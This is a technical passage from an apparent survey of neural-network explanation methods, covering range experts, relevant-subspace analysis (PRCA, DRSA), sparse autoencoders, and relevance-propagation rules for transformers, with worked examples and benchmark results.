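*XpertAI* also includes case studies, because averages over a data set can't show what a user would learn from range experts. One case study uses the same face-age problem, data set and type of network as the study of restructuring. Letzgus and colleagues selected people whose predicted age was above 77 and trained experts for intervals of 38.5 years. The expert for ages up to 38.5 gave positive relevance, meaning evidence for a higher age, to much of the face. The expert for ages above 77 still gave positive relevance to the eyes but gave negative relevance to the area around the mouth, especially the lips and teeth. According to this explanation, these people's mouths pointed to a younger age than their other features did. Plain LRP did not show this change of sign.

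The researchers checked this finding on the original network by replacing the eyes or the mouth in each photograph with the same part of an average face, which looks younger than the people in this group. Replacing the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but replacing the mouth often raised it, even though the new mouth looked younger. This is better evidence than a plausible heatmap because the explanation implied a surprising effect that then occurred in the model being explained. However, the effect didn't occur in every photograph, and a patch from an average face can also differ from the original in sharpness and lighting.

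In the wind-turbine study, Letzgus and colleagues could check relevance against a known loss of power. They used two years of data from a two-megawatt turbine on the Iberian peninsula, about 50,000 ten-minute averages. Turbines produce less power when they don't face directly into the wind. The researchers added misalignments of up to 15 degrees to the data and, when the wind was too weak for full power, multiplied the recorded output by the cubed cosine of the angle. This lowers the output by about 10% at 15 degrees. They then trained a small network to predict the output from the misalignment and the weather, and compared the relevance of the misalignment with the loss they had introduced.

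Plain LRP systematically overstated the losses. With five range experts for different operating conditions, the scores were much closer to the true losses on average, which matters to an operator deciding whether a repair is worthwhile. This is one of the few tests of range experts that measures the size of scores rather than their rank. The results appear only in a chart, with no numerical measure of the error. The network's own typical error was just under 36 kilowatts, while a misalignment of 5 degrees reduces the output of a turbine running near full power by only about 23 kilowatts, so for small misalignments even a perfect explanation of the model could miss the true loss.

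The wine study used integrated gradients, so it didn't need trained substitutes. A network predicted the ratings of several thousand Spanish red wines from their price, vintage, winery and other characteristics. When Letzgus and colleagues explained the ratings of excellent wines in the usual way, price was by far the most important feature. Using range experts, they found that price mattered most in separating excellent wines from poor ones. It mattered less in separating them from average wines and hardly at all in separating them from good ones, where the other quality measures together were much more important. A reader who saw only the usual explanation might conclude that the model treats a high price as the mark of an excellent wine.

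### Choosing the intervals and avoiding new training

The user must choose the number and width of the intervals before training the experts. Letzgus and colleagues recommend at least one expert for every part of the range in which the model behaves differently. A user who doesn't know these parts in advance can plot hidden activations against the predicted output and look for where the pattern changes. Narrower intervals allow more precise questions but leave fewer training examples in each, so the amount of data limits how many experts are practical.

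None of these experiments compares range experts with restructuring or with a network retrained for one reference value. *XpertAI* measures improvement over plain LRP, and the earlier benchmark uses a different score, so the 50.7% gain on digits can't be compared with the 22% reduction in error from restructuring. Restructuring has the practical advantage that the rewritten network always computes the original function. Range experts can be used for several questions after one training run, while restructuring requires new reference activations for each question.

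Letzgus and colleagues suggest a way to avoid training but have not tested it. One could explain the top layers by removing hidden neurons and observing the clipped output, then use LRP only for the layers below. In the auction, neither the sum neuron nor the lead neuron alone brings the price above 1,000 dollars, so each has a Shapley value of 50 dollars. Passing these amounts down with a very large γ gives the bidders 77.5 and 22.5 dollars, the same result as flooding. This approach does not require the top layers to be disentangled, but the sum neuron still gives bidder 2 a share of a profit to which only bidder 1 contributed.

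## Can a hidden layer be separated into independent parts?

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) regroup the neurons of one hidden layer. Relevance then passes through each group separately, which splits a single heatmap into several. The network's function stays the same, whereas restructuring rewrites the top of the network and range experts add new outputs.

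### A layer that changes nothing

Concepts often correspond to combinations of neurons rather than to single ones. A combination is a direction in the space of activations, with one weight per neuron. To read a layer in terms of such directions, Chormai and colleagues insert a "virtual layer" after it. This layer multiplies the activations a by an orthogonal matrix and then reverses the multiplication. The columns of an orthogonal matrix U are perpendicular directions of length 1, so its transpose Uᵀ undoes it. If the columns form K groups U_1 to U_K, then

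h_k = U_kᵀ a and a′ = Σ_k U_k h_k = U Uᵀ a = a

The vector h_k measures how strongly the layer is active along the directions of group k. Since a′ = a, every prediction stays the same.

Suppose LRP has already assigned a relevance R_j to each neuron j of this layer. Applying the basic rule to the second half of the virtual layer gives group k a relevance of

R_k = Σ_j [(U_k h_k)_j / a_j] R_j = (U_kᵀ a)ᵀ (U_kᵀ c), where c_j = R_j / a_j

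The context vector c contains each neuron's relevance divided by its activation, or zero if the neuron is inactive. In the auction with bids of 1,100 and 900 dollars, the activations a are (2,000, 200, 0) and c is (½, ½, 0). The groups' scores add up to aᵀ U Uᵀ c = aᵀc, which is the layer's total relevance, so the virtual layer conserves relevance.

The first half of the virtual layer passes group k's relevance back to the neurons, and neuron j receives a_j (U_k U_kᵀ c)_j. Summed over all groups, this is a_j c_j, neuron j's original relevance. The fractions in the layers below don't depend on the relevance, so the K heatmaps add up to the original heatmap pixel by pixel. The method also works with integrated gradients and the Shapley value, but the approximations that make it computationally feasible there guarantee at most that the heatmaps add up to the output.

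Any orthogonal matrix has these properties, including a random one, so the usefulness of the heatmaps depends on the choice of U.

### Finding the most relevant directions

Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA) looks for the d directions that carry the most relevance on average over a set of inputs, such as 500 photographs of one class. It maximises

E[(Uᵀ a)ᵀ (Uᵀ c)], subject to Uᵀ U = I

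where E is the average over the inputs. For a single direction u, the objective is the average of (u·a)(u·c), which equals ½ uᵀ Σ u with

Σ = E[a cᵀ + c aᵀ]

The unit vector that maximises this expression is the eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue, and the best d directions are the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues. Standard software computes them in one step. Together, these d directions have an average relevance of half the sum of their eigenvalues.

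Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most, usually after subtracting their average. Without that subtraction, PCA is the same as PRCA with c replaced by a. The difference between PCA and PRCA matters when a layer is very active in a direction that doesn't affect the output.

Suppose one neuron measures how bright a photograph is compared with the average, and another measures how striped it is. The output is the second activation, so c is always (0, 1). Two photographs of zebras, one bright and one dark, have activations of (40, 30) and (−40, 30). PCA without subtracting the mean returns the brightness direction, because 40² is larger than 30², but this direction has zero relevance. PRCA returns the stripe direction, which has a relevance of 30.

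ReLU neurons can't output negative numbers, however. If the brightness neuron instead outputs 80 and 0, its average activation is 40, and

Σ = [0, 40; 40, 60]

The eigenvalues are 80 and −20. The first direction is now proportional to (1, 2), so it includes some brightness, which the output ignores. Its average relevance is 40, more than the whole output of 30, and the perpendicular direction has −10. The most relevant direction therefore lies between the direction the output responds to and the direction in which the activations are large.

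Something similar happens in real networks. In one layer of VGG16, the first PRCA direction had an average relevance of 13.63, more than the entire layer's 11.47. Chormai and colleagues attribute the excess to inhibitory signals elsewhere in the layer, which this direction leaves out. That may be true, but the zebra example produces an excess with no negative weights.

### Splitting the relevance into several parts

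PRCA separates the most relevant part of a layer from the rest. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA) divides the layer into several relevant parts. For each input n and group k, it takes the positive part of the group's relevance, R⁺_kn = max(0, R_kn), and maximises

M^0.5 over k of ( M^2 over n of R⁺_kn ), subject to Uᵀ U = I

Here M^p is a generalised mean, which raises the numbers to the power p, averages them and takes the pth root. With p = 2, large values count more, which favours groups that are highly relevant for some inputs and hardly relevant for others. With p = 0.5, small values count more, which penalises a split that leaves one group with little relevance.

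Suppose two photographs each have a relevance of 10 to divide between two groups.

| Split | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Mean over photographs (p = 2) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group explains one photograph | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 7.1 and 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Both groups explain half of everything | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| One group explains everything | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 2.5 |

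The first split, in which the groups specialise, scores better on DRSA's objective. No formula gives the best U directly, so the algorithm starts with a random orthogonal matrix and alternates between a step that improves the objective and one that makes the columns perpendicular again. Chormai and colleagues ran 5,000 iterations from three starting points and kept the best result, which took about ten minutes for a layer with 512 channels.

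For photographs that VGG16 classifies as "basketball", DRSA with four groups produced separate heatmaps for the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball, even though nobody had labelled these parts.

### Results on photographs

The benchmark used NFNet-F0 and two versions of VGG16 to classify ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, and ResNet18 to classify seven types of scene. Chormai and colleagues computed the directions for each class from 10,000 activation vectors, then tested the heatmaps on other photographs. They removed square patches from most to least relevant, filled each gap using the surrounding image, and recorded the class score as patches were removed. A smaller area under the curve of these scores means a better explanation.

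The first test measured how much of the explanation remains if relevance can pass through only one direction. All results in the table use LRP.

| Relevance passes through | VGG16-TV | VGG16-ND | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | 5.97 | 4.98 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 8.22 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 6.81 | 4.55 | 3.98 |
| First direction from PCA | 7.92 | 6.45 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
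| First direction from PRCA | 5.36 | 4.91 | 3.84 | 3.80 |

One PRCA direction was about as good as the whole layer, and better on VGG16-TV. PCA did worse than a random direction on NFNet-F0, where its first direction had an average relevance of −2.22. The zebra example is therefore realistic, because NFNet-F0's activations were largest in a direction that on average counted against the class. On ResNet18, the differences between the last three rows are smaller than the standard error of up to 0.42.

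To test DRSA, the researchers divided the layer into four groups and removed the most relevant patches of all four heatmaps in parallel. If the heatmaps highlight different objects, this removes the evidence faster. They compared DRSA with random groups, with two methods that rely on labelled concepts (NetDissect and IBD), and with DSA, a version of DRSA that uses only the activations and ignores the output.

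| Division into four groups | VGG16-TV | VGG16-ND | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.07 | 3.47 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | 3.03 | – | – |
| IBD | – | – | – | 2.57 |
| DSA | 3.20 | 2.80 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.53 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

DRSA did best on both versions of VGG16. On NFNet-F0, DSA scored the same as DRSA, so taking the output into account brought no measurable benefit there. Even random groups improved on the undivided heatmap, which scored 5.97 on VGG16-TV, so the quality of a division can be judged only by comparing rows. The test also gives higher scores to heatmaps that don't overlap. This is appropriate for a ball and a player's face, but two reasons that involve the same pixels, such as a wing's colour and its texture, would score poorly even if DRSA separated them perfectly.

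The choice between PRCA and PCA may matter less for some purposes. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) used a modified PRCA to decide which parts of a large classifier a small one should imitate. Their version subtracts the average activation and explains the margin between the two most likely classes. Replacing it with PCA lowered the small classifier's accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points in five of six tasks and raised it by 2 points in the sixth.

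### Watermarks, butterflies and manipulated heatmaps

Separate heatmaps can expose a false cue that is hard to see among legitimate evidence in a single heatmap. VGG16 partly recognises cartons by watermarks in Chinese characters, which appear on many of the training photographs. One of four DRSA groups captured these watermarks. When photographs were ranked by that group's relevance, a watermarked one came ahead of an unmarked one 91% of the time, compared with 84% for an established method that clusters whole heatmaps.

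Chormai and colleagues added watermarks to a quarter of the photographs of objects similar to cartons, such as crates and envelopes, which lowered the accuracy from about 82% to 76%. They then subtracted the group's excess relevance from the score for "carton". This recovered 3.6 points, which shows that the group's relevance corresponds to something that affects the classifier's decisions. Retraining the last layer recovered 4.8 points but required examples with artificial watermarks.

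In a second application, DRSA divided the evidence for six kinds of butterfly into eight groups. One group responded to white dots, which monarchs and admirals share, and another to yellow surfaces, which ringlets and sulphurs share. A single heatmap would highlight the wings in all these cases without showing which wing feature mattered.

The last application concerned deliberate manipulation, in which a change to a photograph too small for people to see makes its heatmap resemble that of an unrelated image while barely changing the classifier's output. For 50 photographs of Tibetan terriers, the part of the manipulated heatmap that passed through the first PRCA direction remained closer to the original heatmap than to the fake one. With more directions, the fake heatmap reappeared. This result only hints that the main evidence is harder to manipulate than the rest, because the test covered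 one breed, one layer and one classifier.

### Learned features that may overlap

PRCA and DRSA both require the directions to be perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, criticises PCA for this constraint because the features that networks use often correlate or partly overlap. The same objection applies to PRCA and DRSA. The constraint also prevents them from finding more directions than the layer has neurons.

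A sparse autoencoder avoids both restrictions. It is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

a = Σ_i s_i v_i + b + e

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, s_i is its strength for the given input, b is a constant and e is the remaining error. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 30,000 features for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and allowed 64 to be active at a time. Unlike a virtual layer, this decomposition has an error term. Any relevance that e and b receive belongs to no feature, so the feature heatmaps may not add up to the original.

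Dreyer and colleagues scored each feature by its activation times the gradient of the output, not by LRP. They found hundreds of features that influenced how well an image matched a text for unexpected reasons, such as words with several meanings or writing visible in the image. They also found that a skin lesion classifier built on CLIP relied on the background, and that correcting this made it more robust.

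Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combine sparse autoencoders with LRP. They take the difference in a feature's activation between two sentences and multiply it by the relevance per unit of activation, which plays the same role as the context vector c. They used this score to search Pythia-70M, a small language model, for the features that make a verb agree with its subject. The resulting sets of features were about as faithful to the model as those from integrated gradients and took less computation to find. These results support using LRP to select learned features, but the experiment doesn't test whether heatmaps for those features are correct.

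Choosing features by activation alone is risky with any dictionary. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) switched off single features and compared the change in the model's output with two predictions. When the output changed, predictions from the gradient had the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear model of how activations vary with behaviour. PRCA's use of the context vector is based on the same idea, that a direction matters because of its effect on the output.

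### What happens around a reference value

Chormai and colleagues (2022) tested only classifiers, with zero as the reference value. Their results therefore don't show whether dividing a layer helps explain why a model predicts a price of 1,100 dollars rather than 1,000. Their method separates concepts, but this question requires separating by level or range.

The heatmaps always add up to the original one, so together they explain 1,100 dollars. A user who wants to explain 100 dollars has to decide which heatmaps to discard, and the auction shows why this is difficult. Suppose bidder 1 offers 1,100 and bidder 2 offers 900 in half of the auctions, and the offers are reversed in the other half. The first PRCA direction then has a weight of 0.94 for the sum neuron and 0.24 for each of the two lead neurons. The table shows the result for an auction that bidder 1 wins, with a very large γ in the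 lower layer.

| Part of the hidden layer | Relevance | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PRCA direction | 1,139 | 639 | 500 |
| Everything else | −39 | 11 | −50 |
| Sum | 1,100 | 650 | 450 |

PRCA finds the general price level, which the seller wants to set aside. But the remainder explains −39 dollars instead of 100, and it gives bidder 2 a negative score. Grouping the original neurons would work better here, because the lead neurons pass all of their 100 dollars to bidder 1. The match with the seller's profit is again a coincidence, though.

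DRSA's objective does not favor that grouping. Separating the sum neuron from the lead neurons gives relevances of 1,000 and 100 dollars, for an objective of 433. A rotation that gives each group 550 dollars has an objective of 550, so DRSA would mix the general level into both groups. Rewarding balanced groups helps separate a ball from a court but makes it harder to separate a large effect from a small one.

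A more basic obstacle is that a virtual layer is linear. It can separate directions, but it can't split the activation along a single direction into parts below and above the reference value. Range experts make this split by clipping their outputs.

Replacing a with a − ã in the formula for R_k would combine a virtual layer with the reference activations ã from restructuring. If the hidden layer is the last one and has no output bias, the groups' scores would add up to f(x) − ỹ. They would still depend on the choice of ã, as they do in restructuring.

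LRP's errors in the layers above also carry over to PRCA and DRSA, because both use LRP to compute the context vector. In the earlier network with two cancelling neurons, the positive-only rule assigns 10/11 of the relevance to a neuron whose effect the other cancels. PRCA and DRSA would treat that neuron as highly relevant and could produce a separate, clear heatmap for an input that has no effect on the output.

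## How does relevance propagation work in transformers?

The rules described so far apply to layers that multiply activations by fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, also multiply activations by each other, so LRP needs additional rules for these products. Researchers disagree about which rules to use, and the choice can change an explanation considerably.

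### Attention, softmax and normalisation

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. An attention layer updates a token's list with information from other tokens. It computes a query q for the token being updated, and a key k_i and a value v_i for every token i that it can draw on. The output is a weighted average of the values:

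s_i = q·k_i / √d

A_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_m exp(s_m)

o = Σ_i A_i v_i

The score s_i measures how well the query matches key i, and d is the number of entries in a key. The second line is the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive attention weights A_i that add up to 1. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which keep training stable by dividing the numbers in each token's list by the typical size of those numbers.

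The attention output o is an average of the values v_i weighted by A_i. It resembles the sum inside an ordinary neuron, but both A_i and v_i depend on the input. If LRP treats the attention weights as constants, the values get all the relevance, and the queries and keys, which determine the weights, get none. If it applies the epsilon rule to the values and again to the weights, it distributes the same relevance twice, and the total doubles. Softmax and normalisation don't fit the rules for weighted sums either, because changing any one of their inputs changes all their outputs.

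### The rules of attention-aware LRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed a rule for each of these operations. When a network multiplies N numbers, each factor gets 1/N of the product's relevance. This is also the Shapley value relative to zero, since the product stays at zero until the last factor is present. For attention, the epsilon rule first divides the output's relevance among the terms A_i v_i, and each term's relevance is then split in half. Leaving out the small constant ε, and for values that consist of a single number, this gives

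R(A_i) = R(v_i) = [A_i v_i / (2o)] · R(o)

If the values have several entries, A_i adds up what it receives from each.

The softmax rule comes from a first-order expansion around the actual scores:

R(s_i) = s_i · [R(A_i) − A_i Σ_m R(A_m)]

The expansion leaves a constant term, which absorbs the remaining relevance as a bias would. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all the scores are zero.

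The same expansion would be useless for normalisation, because doubling all the numbers in the list hardly changes the result, so the constant term would absorb almost all the relevance. The rule instead passes each number's relevance back unchanged. This in effect treats the divisor as a constant, as an earlier method called CP-LRP did, and ignores that a large number in one position makes all the others smaller. Achtibat and colleagues justify the rule with deep Taylor decomposition, using zero as the reference point, but that theory is flexible enough to justify many other rules.

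Relevance also passes unchanged through activation functions, and linear layers use the epsilon rule. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, some early implementations left out the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

### One attention step with numbers

Suppose a query of 1 is compared with the keys of two tokens, which are 1.1 and 0, and the tokens' values are 8 and 4. The scores are 1.1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. The output is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 7, and its relevance is also 7.

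The two terms contribute 6 and 1. Each contribution is split equally between the value and its attention weight, so the first value and weight get 3 each, and the second value and weight get 0.5 each. The softmax rule then gives the first score 1.1 × (3 − 0.75 × 3.5) = 0.4125, which is split equally between the query and the first key. The second score is zero, so it gets no relevance. The table compares this with CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants.

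| Quantity | Number | Relevance under AttnLRP | Relevance under CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Value of token 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Query | 1 | 0.206 | 0 |
| Key of token 1 | 1.1 | 0.206 | 0 |
| Key of token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant term of softmax | | 3.088 | 0 |
| Sum | | 7 | 7 |

Under AttnLRP, the constant term absorbs 44% of the relevance, so the scores add up to the output only if they include this term. If both tokens had a value of 8, the output would be 8 whatever the attention weights were. AttnLRP would still send half of the relevance to the weights, and the constant term would absorb all of that half.

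Like gradients, the softmax rule works poorly where a function is flat. If the first score were 10, its weight would be almost 1, and the scores would get practically no relevance, even though they cause the second token to be ignored. Achtibat and colleagues point out that relevance still reaches the inputs through the values.

Some earlier methods avoided a constant term by passing relevance through softmax unchanged. In the example, the second score would have a relevance of 0.5 but a value of 0, and the next step would divide by that value. When Achtibat and colleagues tried this on the language model LLaMA 2, relevance scores reached 10¹⁵ and the explanation looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the scores stayed between −4 and 4.

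### How much the new rules improve explanations

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods by removing tokens or pixels from an input twice, first starting with the most relevant and then with the least relevant. They plotted the model's output for each order, and a larger area between the two curves meant a better ranking. For Mixtral 8x7b, a language model, they measured how often the most relevant token was part of the correct answer to a question about a text. The table shows some of the results.

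| Method | ViT-B-16, photographs | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7b, answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

AttnLRP did best throughout, but not always because of its attention rules. On photographs, it used the gamma rule in many linear layers to reduce noise. When CP-LRP also used the gamma rule, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06, nearly the same as AttnLRP's.

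On Mixtral, CP-LRP's success rate rose from 50% to 70% when the researchers replaced only its attention rules with AttnLRP's. Using the product rule for neurons that multiply two signals raised it to 78%, and the new rules for layers that choose between specialised subnetworks raised it to 96%. More than half of the improvement came from outside the attention layers. The answer test assumes the model relies only on the answer itself, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge isn't entirely accurate.

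Like other forms of LRP, AttnLRP needs only about one backward pass, but it must keep many activations in memory. Four GPUs with 40 gigabytes each did not have enough memory to run it on a 70-billion-parameter model with a text of 4,096 tokens.

### The order of multiplication matters

LRP already depends on how a network computes its function, and the product rule makes it depend on how the network groups factors, too. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product x1·x2·x3, using factors 2, 3 and 4, which give 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the rule assigns half of the relevance to x3 and divides the other half between x1 and x2. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), x1 gets half instead.

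| Method | x1 = 2 | x2 = 3 | x3 = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting, (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal splitting, x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal splitting among all three factors at once | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Change in the output when one factor is set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

For a product of three factors, gradient times input gives the same result whatever the order of multiplication, but the relevance it assigns adds up to three times the output. Halving the relevance at each multiplication restores conservation but makes the result depend on the order. Splitting the relevance among all three factors at once would avoid both problems, but only if the software treats the two multiplications as one product.

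Some efficient transformers omit softmax, so attention is a product of three matrices that can be multiplied in either order. You et al. trained such a network on 14-by-14-pixel images of handwritten digits and wrote a second version with the same weights but the other order of multiplication. Both versions gave the same outputs and classified 85% of the images correctly, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both.

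In ordinary transformers, softmax comes between the two multiplications, so one can't swap their order. You et al. suspect that these models have similar problems, but their experiment doesn't test this.

### Comparing LRP with leaving out one token at a time

You et al. also compared LRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much removing a single token changes the output. These scores depend only on the function the network computes, but each one requires another pass through the network.

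Relevance scores can differ from leave-one-out scores, as the earlier attention step shows. Without token 1, all the attention goes to token 2 and the output falls from 7 to 4, so token 1 has a leave-one-out score of 3. Without token 2, the output rises to 8, so token 2 has a score of −1. AttnLRP gives token 2 a positive score of 0.5, and CP-LRP gives it 1. Neither method accounts for how removing a token increases the attention weights of the others.

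The main experiment used versions of BERT, a twelve-layer language model, trained to classify short film-review excerpts (SST) and longer reviews (IMDB) as positive or negative. The table shows the average correlation with leave-one-out scores and the results of a removal test like the one in the AttnLRP study. Higher values are better for both.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, removal test | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, removal test |
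|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on the short texts, but there was almost no difference on the longer ones. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. They argue that the rule expands softmax only around the actual scores, so it can miss the large effect of removing a token. It may also assign relevance to attention weights that merely reflect softmax's default of spreading attention evenly.

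But unlike AttnLRP, CP-LRP both skips softmax and gives the values all of the relevance instead of half. Transformers add each attention layer's output to its input, so the halving also changes how much relevance flows through the layer relative to this direct connection. We therefore can't attribute the whole difference to softmax. In the digit network, which has no softmax, AttnLRP's correlation with leave-one-out was only 0.07 for one version and −0.07 for the other.

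The researchers then switched off the softmax rule in only some layers. On SST, switching it off in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly more than switching it off in every layer. They conclude that the rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers, but the IMDB results don't fit that conclusion well. There, switching the rule off in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from switching it off in roughly the first seven to nine.

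Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", removing either word may barely change the prediction, so both get low scores even if the model relies on them. On SST, leave-one-out did slightly worse than both LRP variants in the removal test. On IMDB it did much worse, partly because the test removed blocks of 16 tokens but leave-one-out scored tokens one at a time. You et al. add that masked texts may be unlike anything the model has seen.

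These results don't settle which rules are better. CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP in the removal test on IMDB with BERT, but AttnLRP did better on the same kind of reviews with LLaMA 2, so a user would have to test both on their own model. You et al. suggest that treating a whole attention block as one unit might reduce both errors, but they haven't tested this.

### Relevance for the position of a token

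Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers also need information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that earlier variants, including AttnLRP, lose the relevance that belongs to this positional information. Its method, PA-LRP, calculates this relevance separately and adds it to the token's score.

Some models add a position vector P to the token embedding E. The epsilon rule then gives the position the fraction P/(P + E) of each entry's relevance. Other models, such as LLaMA, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the position. For these models, PA-LRP assigns half the relevance of the rotated queries and keys to the rotation. It does this in every layer and sums only the positive results.

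Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP by adding or removing tokens in order of relevance. On film reviews, an error measure for LLaMA 2-7B was 6.52 with PA-LRP, compared with 7.63 with AttnLRP. For LLaMA 3-8B, the error fell by about 8% on multiple-choice questions but only 3% when the model predicted the next word of a Wikipedia text. For the smaller Tiny-LLaMA, the full method reduced the error by 39%, from 8.07 to 4.92, but did slightly worse than AttnLRP on one of the four measures. The 51% improvement that the paper reports for this model comes from a variant that uses only the positional relevance.

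For image classifiers, PA-LRP was better at identifying unimportant regions. When the researchers removed the most important regions first, it did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons.

Part of the benefit may come from how PA-LRP adds up the scores. Without separate positive sums for each layer, its result for LLaMA 2-7B on another measure fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Because PA-LRP leaves out negative relevance, its final scores no longer add up to the output and can't show what lowered it.

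### Rules for operations instead of layers

Every new type of layer normally requires new LRP code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as additions and matrix multiplications. Its program, DynamicLRP, applies these rules using the record of operations that standard software keeps for computing gradients.

This record doesn't always contain the numbers LRP needs. The gradient of a sum a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't need to store a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance between the two terms. When they are missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues towards the input until it finds stored numbers from which it can recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and passes it on through the operations it skipped.

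DynamicLRP has rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the 15 text, image and sound models that Lee and Millan Arias checked. This shows that it runs on many models, but not that its explanations are correct. On the image classifier ViT-b-16, it matched AttnLRP's score of 1.46 in a removal test and was about 60% faster, but used about 70% more memory. On VGG16, it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP program.

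They also tested two language models that answer questions about a text. The most relevant token was within the model's own answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. RoBERTa answers by marking the start and end of a passage, so an explanation that only highlighted the marked words would also do well. The test didn't include other attribution methods for these models.

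The details of the rules still matter. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing the relevance of an addition among its terms in proportion to their absolute sizes. In the taxi example, such a rule made the vouchers appear to raise the fare.

### Current uses

Researchers can use the relevance of hidden neurons to find parts of a language model worth examining. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for the AttnLRP software LXT, recommends using this relevance to label neurons or sparse autoencoder features and to steer the text a model generates.

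Achtibat and colleagues examined a case where Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". They identified a highly relevant neuron that responded to texts about cold. When they switched it off and strongly activated a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. This confirms that the neurons influence the output, but one example isn't enough to establish how reliably relevance finds such neurons.

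*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses AttnLRP to change a model's behaviour as it runs. Models that answer questions about images sometimes describe objects that aren't there, and the paper links these errors to low relevance of the image. Before each new word, the method adjusts the keys and values to increase the relevance of the image tokens, while a penalty keeps the predicted words close to the original ones. The model's weights don't change, and the adjustments are discarded after each word.

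For LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs rose from 79.8% to 87.9%, slightly above the 87.0% of the best competing method. The share of image descriptions with at least one invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%, but the share of present objects that the descriptions mentioned also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. These results show that the relevance scores are useful for steering the model, but not that they divide the output correctly.

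*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses LRP to find which variables in a time series influence which others. It trains a transformer to forecast the series, computes relevance for many forecasts and averages the absolute scores for each input. A high average suggests a causal link. The average is a substitute for the typical slope of the forecast with respect to that input. However, relevance also depends on the input's value, so the inputs need a sensible zero point.

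### Transformers and a chosen output value

All of these experiments explain a model's plain output rather than its difference from a chosen value. For language models, the plain output is usually a logit, the number that softmax converts into a word's probability. Zero has no special meaning for a logit, because adding 5 to all the logits leaves every probability unchanged. It is more natural to ask why one word's logit is higher than another's, and LRP can explain this by subtracting one word's relevance scores from the other's. This requires two outputs, so it doesn't help with a model that predicts a single number, such as a price.

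In a transformer that predicts prices, subtracting 1,000 dollars at the output would fail for the same reason as in simpler networks, because all AttnLRP rules are linear in the relevance they receive.

The attention step with an output of 7 shows how these methods can give too little relevance to the query and keys. If both scores were equal, each token would have a weight of ½ and the output would be 6. Relative to that reference point, the difference of 1 comes entirely from the attention weights, because the values are the same in both cases. AttnLRP gives the query and keys only 0.41 of the 7, or about 6%, and CP-LRP gives them nothing. Rescaling the AttnLRP explanation doesn't change the 6% share.

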